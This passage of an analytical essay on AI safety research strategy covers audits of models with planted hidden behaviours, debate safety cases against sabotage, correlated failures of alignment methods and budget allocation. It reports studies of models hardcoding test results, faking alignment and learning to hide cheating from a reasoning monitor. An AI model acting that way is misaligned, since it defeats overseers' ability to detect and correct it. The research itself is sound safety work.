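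These tools helped only on the easiest targets, the models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. They raised the average success rate on those models from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models that had learned from conversations and had the same milder training, success was about 34 percent with or without the tools. With the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered success by 3.5 points on models that had learned from documents and 3.8 points on those that had learned from conversations.

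Even the results that most favour white-box tools don't show that an auditor needs them. One document-trained model argued against AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. The default agent discovered this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, compared with 8 for an agent with sparse autoencoders and 14 for one with activation oracles. Agents with scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion, neither of which uses the model's activations, each discovered it in 15.

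Honesty steering, which pushes a model's activations towards honest answers, cut the agent's success rate from 35.5 to 22.3 percent. Steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. The developer in the earlier examples could always ignore such unhelpful evidence, but the agent used its limited budget to follow it up.

### Why an accurate tool may not help an investigator

Before running the agents, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether each tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the agents, and the researchers give three reasons why.

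Agents underuse good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents could prefill the model's responses, they often wrote openings that the model would probably have produced anyway.

Noise also distracts agents from methods that would have worked. Agents that read summaries from Petri, the automated auditing tool, questioned the model about a third as often as the default agent, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The agents that read summaries succeeded in 30.9 percent of runs. The summaries helped them spot models that gave in to users too readily, but they detected a model's concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 for the default agent.

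The last difficulty is turning evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results. Sparse autoencoders found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which are a strong clue to someone who already knows about the hardcoding, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code.

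Scaffolding mainly fixed the underuse, by doing work that a more diligent investigator would have done unprompted. Sheshadri and colleagues expect scaffolding to matter less as agents become more capable. If so, scaffolding and investigator skill are substitutes, but the tool helps only with at least one of them.

### How much depends on the planted behaviour

Results from auditing games also depend on how researchers planted the behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares 61 small models trained with seven techniques. The success of white-box tools varied greatly with the technique, even among models that showed the behaviour equally strongly. More realistic training often made the behaviour harder to find.

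Planted behaviours can make the tools look too bad as well as too good. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, note that narrow training can damage a model's general abilities. When they re-examined 19 models from the *Lottery* collection, the logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their original abilities. They also audited 163 models of their own with a planted bias in medical reasoning. All three of their white-box tools helped to uncover a bias about race, but steering made a bias about age harder to uncover, by 0.21 on a five-point scale. A developer who doesn't know what is wrong with a model can't tell which of these cases it resembles.

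### Behaviours that nobody planted

Planting a behaviour in a model can leave an obvious trace. If researchers have trained a model to keep a word secret, that word may be active at the start of its answers even though nothing in the prompt suggests it, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether interpretability tools also explain behaviours that nobody planted. Its system, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations. An AI agent picks out unexpected behaviours and edits the prompts to find out what causes them.

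In one case, when describing a short function with parameters named "max" and "min", Google's Gemma-3-27B got the function's output range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. Because this change was measured, it can be used to answer whether renaming the parameters would change how often the model makes the error, even though people may disagree about why. CHIVE counts the answer as yes if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and no if it changed it by at most 15, and discards the cases in between.

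To test the tools, Karvonen and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a description of the edit, and asked how likely the edit was to matter. Without tools, Claude's AUROC was 0.814 on 1,294 questions about Gemma. With up to five uses of a tool per question, it was 0.810 with activation oracles, 0.808 with a natural-language autoencoder and 0.812 with sparse autoencoders. The tools didn't help GPT-5.5 either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder. Claude Fable 5 optimised the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but this produced no gain.

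Opus did use the tools' output. The autoencoder's descriptions mostly made it more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on edits that mattered and rose from 74 to 81 percent on edits that didn't. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the edits that mattered, so Opus had to guess the connection, which it could already do from the conversation.

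The tools had to be read-only, because an investigator who could edit the prompt or steer the model would be running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. The rule is fair, but it excludes steering, including the kind that developers use against evaluation awareness, so CHIVE doesn't measure its value. Nobody knows the highest possible score, because some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without trying them. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on more than 36,000 such prediction questions each, and both ended up about level with Opus reading the conversation, which hints that the ceiling may be near.

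CHIVE also covers only behaviours that a clean edit to the prompt can explain, and developers don't need interpretability for those. They want it for cases such as unspoken evaluation awareness, where there may be no sentence they could delete to reveal the cause. Karvonen and colleagues defend their questions as a proxy, arguing that a tool that fails where its answers can be checked deserves less trust where they can't. That seems right, though a tool could be poor at tracing causes in a prompt and still good at detecting evaluation awareness.

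### What a null result shows

Experiments can easily fail to distinguish a tool with no promise from a promising one that is not yet reliable enough to help, because neither raises an investigator's score. Suppose, for example, an investigator finds 35 percent of hidden behaviours through conversation alone. A tool helps with the rest only if its output contains the vital clue and the investigator recognises the clue and follows it up. The table shows how many percentage points the tool adds to the investigator's score.

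| Output contains the clue | Investigator uses 20% of clues | Investigator uses 80% of clues |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| 20% of the time | 2.6 | 10.4 |
| 80% of the time | 10.4 | 41.6 |

With 896 runs per configuration, as in AuditBench, the difference between two success rates has a standard error of about 2.3 points even if all the runs are independent, so a gain of 2.6 points would be statistically indistinguishable from zero. Improving either the tool or the investigator would increase that gain by about 8 points, and improving both would increase it by 39.

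An experiment that varies tool quality and investigator skill together could therefore tell the two kinds of tool apart. Skill is easier to vary, by using stronger agents, better scaffolding or human experts. To vary quality, the researchers who planted a behaviour could write the ideal tool output and then dilute it with irrelevant or false statements. This would show how good the output has to be before each investigator benefits, and how far a real tool falls short. Three levels of each factor, with 896 runs per combination, would take about 8,000 runs, fewer than the roughly 11,600 in AuditBench.

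Research on diagnosing software faults offers a small example of this design. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026) tests four models of different ability with each of several levels of tools. Tools that analysed the evidence helped all four models identify the type of failure. But a larger set of tools disrupted one model's search and reduced its accuracy in locating faults in one test system by 33.9 points. Testing only that model would have led researchers to reject tools that helped other models.

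It also helps to measure what a tool's output contains separately from whether the investigator succeeds. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by hidden rules that used one to four of ten attributes, such as colour and age. An AI agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When the models explained their rules accurately, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, tools that trace how strongly each input influences the output raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points, and the other white-box tools gave no reliable improvement.

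With rules that used four attributes, the best influence-tracing tool raised accuracy by only 3.6 points, but it raised the agent's score for naming the right attributes by 22.7 points. The agent also needed each attribute's cut-off to predict decisions, and the tool didn't supply it. The sparse autoencoders' signals were no better than chance at showing which attributes mattered, so no investigator could have used them well. Measuring only accuracy would have understated the difference between the two tools.

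By the same reasoning, the disappointing results in AuditBench and CHIVE have different causes. In AuditBench, the tools' outputs often contained the clue but a small model failed to use it, so the same tools may work better with a more capable model. In CHIVE, three strong predictors did not improve with the tools, and the outputs almost never contained the causal link they needed, so the weakness is in the tools or in the activations themselves.

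Bazzani and Mossing (2026) have begun to vary tool quality in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They gave the autoencoder activations from more layers and earlier positions in the text, and rewarded it for true claims. These changes improved most of its scores, but not its ability to show whether a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer, which is a small version of CHIVE's question. Longer training didn't improve that ability either. They suggest three possible reasons why a description lacks useful information. The activations may not contain it, in which case no amount of work on this kind of tool will find it. Training may not reward the tool for reporting it, which calls for a different training objective. Or the tool may still be learning to report it, in which case more of the same work would help.

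Bazzani and Mossing think the activations may well lack the information needed to answer questions about causes. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether better activation tools would be enough or whether investigators need access to a model's weights or circuits. The influence-tracing tools that worked in Pando are obvious candidates to test next, because they measure how an input affects the output instead of describing what the model represents, and CHIVE did not include any.

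## Methods that must all work, back each other up or interfere

Suppose a developer has three safety methods, each with a 50 percent chance of working, and can raise one of them to 90 percent. If all three must work, the chance of success is the product of their reliabilities:

p₁ × p₂ × p₃

The improvement adds 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10. If the other two methods already stand at 90 percent, it adds 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324. Now suppose instead that any one method is enough and that the methods fail independently. The chance of success is then

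1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃)

and the same improvement adds 0.10 when the others stand at 50 percent, but only 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.004 when they stand at 90. Methods that must all work are therefore complements, and methods that back each other up are substitutes.

| Methods raised from 50% to 90% | Success if all must work | Success if any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 87.5% |
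| One | 22.5% | 97.5% |
| Two | 40.5% | 99.5% |
| All three | 72.9% | 99.9% |

The first improvement adds 10 percentage points in both columns, so a funder who has seen only its effect can't tell whether the next will add 18 points or 2.

The economist Michael Kremer modeled the first arrangement in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In his model, workers make a product in many steps, and a mistake at any step can ruin most of its value. A careful worker is therefore worth more alongside other careful workers, and firms end up grouping people of similar skill. The same reasoning applies to safety methods. Suppose a lab has two projects that each need three working components, and it has three components with a 90 percent chance of working and three with a 50 percent chance. Putting the three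 better components in one project gives a 76 percent chance that at least one project works, while splitting them two and one gives 54 percent.

When all the methods must work, the weakest usually deserves the most attention. If three methods have reliabilities of 90, 90 and 30 percent, the chance of success is 24 percent. Raising the weakest by ten points adds 8 points to that chance, while raising one of the others by ten adds less than 3. If any one method is enough, the same ten points do more good on a strong method than on the weak one. These comparisons assume that a point of reliability takes the same effort for every method, which may not be true. Suppose instead that a unit of effort halves a method's errors. When all the methods must work, spending it on the weakest then adds 28 points, compared with 1.4 for either of the others. When any one is enough, it makes no difference which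 method improves, because halving any one failure rate halves the chance that all fail.

When methods are complements, increasing returns are a reason to fund the whole bundle rather than put all the money into a single method. If three methods must all work, perfecting one and leaving the other two at 50 percent gives a 25 percent chance of success, whereas bringing all three to 80 percent gives a 51 percent chance.

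### A safety case built on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe such a bundle in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which outlines how a developer might argue that an AI agent doing research inside an AI company will not sabotage the work. The developer trains the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about a question and training rewards the one a human judge picks as the winner. If lies are easier to expose than to defend, honesty should be the best strategy.

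Four claims must hold for this safety case to succeed. Training must have brought the debaters close to their best possible play. Best play must be honest, so that the agent gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases. The error rate must stay low after deployment, which the developer tries to ensure by continuing the training. And the agent must be deployed where so few errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome. If each claim had an independent 90 percent chance of being true, all four would hold with a probability of 66 percent. For all four to hold with a probability of 95 percent, each would need a 98.7 percent chance of being true.

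The claims in turn depend on assumptions that need one another. One is an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model isn't avoiding certain winning strategies to keep training from reinforcing them. Another is that a debater can't win with an obfuscated argument, a false one whose flaw neither side can feasibly find. Human judgements must also reliably reward correct answers. Buhl and colleagues note that exploration guarantees are much more useful when the developer can trust the reward, since more thorough exploration under a bad reward need not lead to better outcomes. They don't yet know how to obtain these guarantees and expect to need new techniques that look inside the model. They consider the argument weak with current methods.

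The product formula is too strict for some parts of the sketch. If sabotage would take fifty bad actions in a well-designed sandbox and five in a poor one, a higher error rate is acceptable in the better one, so restricting the agent partly substitutes for training it well. The assumption that small changes in the debaters' probability estimates don't change the outcome matters more for usefulness than for safety, because when it fails, the protocol that Buhl and colleagues have in mind returns no answer.

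The formula also leaves out the other uses of partial progress. Buhl and colleagues think incremental work on debate is valuable even if developers mostly rely on AI to do alignment research, because debate could be part of that research and people who understand alignment better can better evaluate AI-generated solutions. The debate argument works only if all four claims hold, but a developer could combine it with independent arguments based on experiments or on the model's internals, so that it is one backup among several.

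### Generating research and judging it

AI systems can generate research ideas much faster than people. A developer can benefit from this only if they can tell the good ideas from the bad, so generating ideas and judging them are complements.

Automated research already works well when benchmarks can be used to judge the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open-weight models. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed training methods, tested each for about half an hour on one GPU, and used the scores to choose what to try next. Their best methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

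Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't see its score and revise it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflated it somewhat. Much of the agents' advantage may therefore have come from seeing their scores. When Chen and colleagues gave new agents a human idea to start from, they did no better than agents that chose their own direction. For these failures, human proposals seem to substitute for AI proposals, and a good benchmark complements either.

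The scoring rule made the benchmarks complements too. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and a method's score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap to perfect performance it closed on each. A method that closed 90 percent of the gap on one benchmark, 30 percent on another and none on a third would have an arithmetic mean of 40 percent but a geometric mean of zero. Agents therefore had to improve every benchmark. When they optimised only one, the result did not generalise.

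Many safety questions have no benchmark, and someone has to judge a proposal before there are results to score. Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE* (2026), tested whether AI models can do this. They showed models 92 pairs of AI-written proposals for safety research and asked which of each pair an experienced researcher had preferred. Claude Fable 5 was right 60 percent of the time at its highest effort level, and every other model scored within the range expected by chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that human experts would score 77 percent.

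Human judgement was also unreliable. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with colleagues' preferences only 53 percent of the time. The 77 percent estimate applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because one researcher had a strong and confident preference after discussion. A commenter on *TASTE* at the online forum LessWrong doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals before the discussion, or six minutes each, and both they and the models might do better with more time.

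To see how much judging matters, suppose one proposal in ten is worth pursuing and a judge picks a winner by knockout, comparing proposals in pairs. The judge's accuracy is the chance that it picks a good proposal over a bad one, and its errors are independent. The table shows the chance that the winner is worth pursuing.

| Judge's accuracy | 1 proposal | 8 proposals | 64 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
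| 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| 77% | 10% | 31% | 69% |
| 100% | 10% | 57% | 99.9% |

Generating more proposals achieves nothing if the judge is no better than a coin toss. Going from 8 to 64 proposals adds 9 percentage points if the judge is right 60 percent of the time and 38 points if it is right 77 percent of the time. Cheaper generation makes better judging more valuable, and an organisation that invests only in generation will soon get little return on its spending.

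The table overstates the benefit of large tournaments if the judge makes the same mistake every time. *TASTE* measures agreement with researchers, who may share blind spots. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research could look compelling but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, making a developer confident in a misaligned system. A larger tournament would then give more chances to proposals whose flaws the judge can't see.

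Some evidence suggests that AI proposals are well suited to fooling a hurried judge. For *IdeaTaste* (2026), researchers compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that human communities in the same research areas went on to publish. In blind reviews, experts rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. (The comparison covers research in general and isn't specific to safety.)

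### Backups that fail together

A second judge would help only if it didn't share the first one's blind spots, and the same holds for backups of every kind. Suppose that a common cause defeats all of a developer's methods with probability *c*. If it doesn't occur, each of *n* methods works independently with probability *p*. The chance that they all fail is

c + (1 − c) × (1 − p)ⁿ

which never falls below *c*, however many methods the developer adds. If *c* is 1 percent and *p* is 90 percent, one method leaves a 10.9 percent chance of failure, two leave 2.0 percent, three leave 1.10 percent and four leave 1.01. With three methods in place, adding a fourth removes 0.09 percentage points of risk. Halving the common cause removes 0.5 points, more than five times as much.

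Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate the extremes with ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 10 percent of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated, in which case ten safeguards protect no better than one.

They then ask how far real alignment techniques share failure modes, meaning conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. They compare seven techniques against seven such conditions. Three techniques are cheap and fit easily into current training: learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

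- very high or suddenly rising capabilities;
- a model that starts pretending to be aligned early in training;
- emergent misalignment, where narrow training on something like insecure code makes a model behave badly in many other areas;
- tasks whose results are nearly as hard to evaluate as to produce;
- dangerous generalisation from alignment training to new situations.

Using all three would therefore provide much less protection than three independent methods would. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, a family of methods that includes activation steering. Debate may expose a model that is pretending to be aligned, and representation engineering can still work under several conditions that threaten debate, including collusion between the debaters. Dangerous generalisation is the only condition that clearly threatens both, and six of the seven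 techniques are vulnerable to it.

A count of shared conditions is a rough guide to risk, because one likely condition can matter more than five remote ones and a shared failure mode doesn't make every technique certain to fail. Suppose a dangerous condition has a 20 percent chance of arising, and each of three methods has a 50 percent chance of failing if it arises and a 1 percent chance otherwise. All three fail together 2.5 percent of the time, about twenty times the 0.13 percent expected if their failures were equally frequent but independent. Yet ten such methods would all fail together only 0.02 percent of the time, because the floor at *c* applies only when the common cause defeats every method.

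Dung and Mai call their ratings exploratory, and some look unstable. For example, in iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems. Dung and Mai rate this technique as not vulnerable to deception or collusion in their table, but warn in their discussion that it may be prone to both. They also count the cost of safety as a failure mode, since a company may refuse to use an expensive technique. Adding a backup can't fix that, because the company has to pay for both.

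Dung and Mai's main recommendation is still sound. A technique that fails often, but for its own reasons, can add more to a set of techniques than a more reliable one that fails when the others do. Suppose a developer's existing methods leave a 1 percent risk that comes entirely from a shared cause. A new method that works half the time under that cause removes half the risk, while one that always fails under it removes none, even if it works 99 percent of the time in every other situation. However, the two techniques Dung and Mai favour can back each other up only if a developer can use both on the same model, and Dung and Mai know of no highly capable general system trained with debate. Until someone shows that the two are compatible, the value of work on either depends partly on work to combine them.

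### Combining human and AI judgement

People and AI systems might back each other up well, since they may make different mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested this on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is being deceptive. Groups of three human raters, answering without help, were right on 62.5 percent of the questions, and a Claude Sonnet model was right on 65.3 percent. The people were right and the model wrong on 12.7 percent, so someone who always knew which to trust would have scored 78.0 percent.

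Their errors overlapped, with both wrong on 22 percent of the questions rather than the 13 percent expected if the errors were independent. But combining two models would have helped less than combining either one with people. On the questions that Shi and colleagues held out for testing, perfect selection between Sonnet and Google's Gemini would have been right on 75 percent, compared with 78 or 79 percent for selection between people and either model.

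Shi and colleagues use "complementarity" to mean that the combination beats the better of its two parts, which can also happen when the parts are substitutes. Even this requires a third component, a rule for choosing between the human answer and the AI answer. Exactly one of the two was right on 28.2 percent of the questions. Always trusting the AI gets 55 percent of those right, so a selection rule helps only if it does better. A rule that was right on 70 percent of them would raise overall accuracy from 65.3 percent to 69.5 percent.

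None of the selection methods met this standard consistently. Most relied on confidence, for example choosing the human answer whenever the model's confidence fell below some level. Shi and colleagues tried 260 configurations, and even with the best-performing rule for each, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below the better single source. The methods fell short because the confidence scores did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for this, and agreement among the human raters had one of 0.64. More accurate raters would raise the highest accuracy the system could reach, but its actual accuracy would improve little without a better way to choose between the human and model answers.

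Giving the raters AI assistance also helped little overall, and it made them worse backups. In one version, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with reasons. In another, Gemini split the question into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. Overall human accuracy changed little, reaching 61.7 percent with the first kind of help and 64.5 percent with the second. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong, the first kind cut human accuracy from 36.7 percent to 20.6 percent, and on questions that Gemini got wrong, the second cut it from 36.2 percent to 21.8 percent.

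People given the second kind of help were therefore more accurate but less useful for catching the AI's errors. With perfect selection, Gemini and unassisted people would reach 76.6 percent, while Gemini and assisted people would reach only about 71. Shi and colleagues caution that they did not establish that the assistance caused the differences between conditions. They suggest showing people evidence without the model's verdict, or asking for their judgement before they see any advice. Either might keep people's errors more independent of the AI's, which would make their second opinion more useful.

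### When one method damages another

Two methods interfere when using both works less well than using one of them alone. With ordinary substitutes, adding the second method still helps somewhat. A developer who assumes that an extra safeguard can at worst be redundant will overlook interference.

Suppose a model would take 100 shortcuts, such as gaming a test instead of solving the problem it was given. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning catches 90 of them and lets 10 through. A training penalty for shortcuts, used alone, reduces the 100 to 60. If the two methods didn't affect each other, using both would let 6 through. But the penalty may also teach the model to stop writing about its shortcuts. If the monitor's catch rate falls to 60 percent as a result, 24 get through, more than twice as many as with the monitor alone. Adding the penalty helps only if the catch rate stays above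 about 83 percent.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI demonstrated this problem in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a model on programming tasks that it could cheat on, while a second model read its reasoning for signs of cheating. When they penalised reasoning that revealed the cheating, the model learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. Anyone who judged the training by the model's reasoning would have overestimated its success, and a monitor that relied on that reasoning would have had less evidence of cheating. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers not to put strong optimisation pressure on a model's reasoning. Following this advice means giving up a possible training signal to keep the reasoning useful to a monitor.

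Training against one failure can also make another worse. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way when irrelevant parts of a prompt change, can reinforce misaligned tendencies the model already has. They therefore required Claude Sonnet 5 to address all ten failures together when it worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. They rejected any solution that significantly worsened one of the failures, made Opus more aware of being tested or made it refuse more harmless requests, though these checks can't catch side effects that nobody thought to measure. The best solution that passed scored 65 percent in an automated audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model.

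## Dividing a fixed budget when returns are increasing

Suppose a funder has a fixed budget and several methods to support, knows each method's value curve, and the methods do not interact. Write *xᵢ* for the amount method *i* receives, *fᵢ* for its value curve and *B* for the budget. The funder has to choose the amounts that maximise

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ), where x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = B

If every curve is concave, the best plan gives all the funded methods the same marginal return, which is the value of a little more money. If one method had a higher marginal return than another, the funder could gain by moving money to it until the two returns were equal. Suppose *x* units of money are worth 2√*x* when spent on method A and √*x* when spent on method B, and the budget is 10 units. The marginal returns are equal when A gets 8 units and B gets 2, for a total value of 7.1. An even split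 gives 6.7, and putting everything on A gives 6.3. B should therefore get some of the money, even though A is worth twice as much at every level of funding.

When returns are convex, moving money to the method with the higher marginal return raises that return further, so the funder ends up spending everything on one method. If spending *x* units on either of two methods produces *x*² units of value, spending 10 on one produces 100, while spending 5 on each produces 50 in total. To pick the method, the funder should compare what each would achieve with the whole budget. A method that produces *x*²/4 adds almost nothing at first, but it produces more than a method that produces *x* for any budget above 4.

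With S-shaped curves, at most one funded method should be in its convex range. If two were, the total return could be raised by moving a little money from the one with the lower marginal return to the other (or in either direction if their marginal returns are equal). Because both curves bend upwards there, the method receiving money would gain more than its marginal return implies, and the other would lose less.

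The one exception can matter. Suppose each method is worth *x*² up to 1 unit and gains almost nothing after that, and the budget is 1.5. The best plan puts 1 unit into one method and the remaining half unit into a second, for a total value of 1.25. An even split between the two gives 1.125. Srivastava and Bullo, in *Hybrid Combinatorial Optimization*, study how a person watching several camera feeds should divide their time when accuracy on each feed is an S-shaped function of the time spent on it. They conclude that if the curves are identical, the best plan divides the time equally among some number of the feeds. That holds for the curve in the next example but not for the one here, which flattens too abruptly.

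### How to spend 12 units

Let each method's value be

f(x) = x²/(x² + 9)

Returns increase up to about 1.7 units and diminish afterwards. The value per unit of money, *f*(*x*)/*x*, peaks at 1/6 when the method receives 3 units, which is its efficient scale. The table shows what 12 units achieve when the funder divides them equally among different numbers of methods. The third column gives the total benefit if *f* is the benefit from each method and the benefits add up. The last column gives the chance that at least one method succeeds if *f* is each method's chance of success and the methods fail independently.

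| Methods funded | Units each | Total benefit | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.94 | 94.1% |
| 2 | 6 | 1.60 | 96.0% |
| 3 | 4 | 1.92 | 95.3% |
| 4 | 3 | 2.00 | 93.8% |
| 6 | 2 | 1.85 | 89.0% |
| 12 | 1 | 1.20 | 71.8% |

If the methods' benefits are additive, no division can beat giving four methods 3 units each. A method never returns more than 1/6 per unit, so 12 units can't return more than 2, which this division achieves.

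If one success is enough, funding two methods at 6 units each works best. The methods' chances of failure multiply, so the value of each unit depends on the proportion by which it cuts a method's chance of failure. The first 3 units cut that chance from 100 percent to 50, a 50 percent reduction, and the next 3 cut it from 50 percent to 20, a 60 percent reduction. A method is therefore worth funding well past 3 units, and the efficient scale for this purpose is about 5.9 units.

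The best number of methods to fund depends on how the budget compares with the efficient scale. If benefits add up and the budget is 3 units, funding one method gives a total benefit of 0.50, while splitting the budget between two gives 0.40 and among three gives 0.30. A second method is worth funding once the budget passes 4.2 units, a third at 7.3 and a fourth at 10.4. In general, it is worth going from *m* methods to *m* + 1 once the budget passes 3√(*m*(*m* + 1)). If only twelve methods are worth considering, a funder with more than about 34.5 units should support all of them, and each will be in the range where returns diminish. From then on the funder can follow the ordinary rule for concave curves. Increasing returns are a reason to leave good methods unfunded only while the budget is too small to bring them all near their efficient scale.

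The jump also appears when we vary the price of money, meaning what each unit could achieve elsewhere. At a price of 0.10, a method with this curve should get 4.4 units. At 0.15 it should get 3.3, at 1/6 it should get 3, and at any higher price it should get nothing. Srivastava and Bullo show that S-shaped curves produce such a drop to zero at a critical price. Two funders who disagree only slightly about a method can therefore end up with one funding it at full scale and the other not at all.

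### When the curves differ

A common rule for giving is to put each unit of money wherever it does the most good at the moment. This works when all the curves are concave, but it can give a much worse result when some are S-shaped. Suppose the alternative to the S-shaped methods is a safe project worth 0.12 per unit. The first unit on an S-shaped method adds only 0.10, so someone following the rule would put all 12 units into the safe project and achieve 1.44 instead of 2.0.

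Ranking methods by their value per unit at efficient scale can fail too, because funding the top-ranked method may leave too little to complete another. Suppose the budget is 10 units, method A needs 7 and is worth 10, and methods B and C need 5 each and are worth 6 each. A has the best value per unit, but funding it leaves only 3 units, which isn't enough for B or C. The funder does better by funding B and C, which together are worth 12.

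Agrali and Geunes (2009), in *Solving knapsack problems with S-curve return functions*, prove that finding the best division among many different curves is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. But Udell and Boyd (2014), in *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids*, found that their algorithm gets close to the best answer very quickly on problems of practical interest. Computation is therefore unlikely to hold back a funder choosing among a few dozen safety methods. The harder problem is that nobody knows the curves, including where any reliability bars lie.

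### Is variance a reason to diversify?

In 2022, AI safety researchers argued about whether the field should diversify. Advocates of diversification warned that if the whole field backs the option with the highest expected value and that option fails, the field fails too. They pointed out that investors hold portfolios for this reason. They accepted that an individual researcher may do best to specialise, but worried that people with similar judgement would all specialise in the same thing. Their example was that the field had put too much of its early effort into reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, and too little into deep learning more broadly.

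A critic replied that the comparison with finance is mistaken, because investors give up some expected return to reduce variance, whereas people trying to prevent a catastrophe should make it as unlikely as possible. The critic argued that the right division depends on what each person is good at and on whether each further person adds more or less than the last. The critic expected returns to increase at first, because research is very hard to do alone, and to diminish later. The critic also thought it plausible that alignment work reduces the risk only once it is fully mature. If so, it could be right to put everything into the path most likely to lead to AGI (AI that can do most of what people can).

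In the 12-unit example, spreading the money is better even though the critic is right that variance doesn't matter. If benefits add up, four methods have an expected value of 2.0, compared with 0.94 for one. If one success is enough, the only possible outcomes are success and failure, so a funder who maximises the chance of success has no further reason to care about variance. Two methods at 6 units each are more likely to produce a success than one at 12 because the second may work when the first fails. The advocates' fear of a single failed bet is reasonable, but the chance of success already accounts for it. A funder who counted it twice might choose four methods at 3 units each, which are less likely to produce a success than two at 6.

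The argument about maturity depends on the budget. Suppose AGI could arrive by path A, B or C, with probabilities of 40, 30 and 20 percent, and each path needs its own alignment method, which is worth nothing until it is mature. AGI will arrive by only one path, so the chance of having a mature method for it is the sum of the probabilities of the paths covered. The table shows the best way to spend a budget of 12 units.

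| Units needed to mature a method | Methods to fund | Chance that the right method is ready |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B and C | 90% |
| 6 | A and B | 70% |
| 10 | A | 40% |
| 13 | None | 0% |

Backing only the most likely path is right if maturity takes 10 units, but it would be a serious mistake if maturity takes 4. If it takes 13, the money should go to something else. The critic therefore can't justify backing a single path just by showing that alignment work must be mature to help. The critic would also have to show that the field can afford to bring only one method to maturity.

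The same uncertainty affects the advocates' historical example. If the early field had enough people for only one line of research at an efficient scale, it was right to concentrate, and its mistake was to pick the wrong line. If it had enough for two, concentrating was itself the mistake. (The critic did agree that a diverse field is probably good on balance, because it shows people which methods work.)

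The advocates also pointed out that many factors in safety multiply, which makes them complements. This is a reason to fund every part of a bundle, but not to fund several bundles. If three methods must all work, spending 12 units on one bundle gives a 26 percent chance of success, while splitting the same money between two bundles gives a 6 percent chance that at least one works.

They also argued that problems take more resources to solve the longer people neglect them, so the field should work on many at once. But a field can also cover several methods by taking them in turn. Suppose it gets 3 units a year for four years and earlier work keeps its value. If it completes one method a year, the total benefit is 0.5 after the first year, then 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. If it advances all four methods together, the total is 0.24, then 0.80, 1.44 and 2.0. Both plans reach the same total in the fourth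 year, but taking the methods in turn gives a higher total until then, which matters if dangerous AI arrives sooner than expected. That advantage disappears if each method takes several years regardless of how many people work on it.

### Whether more people speed up a line of research

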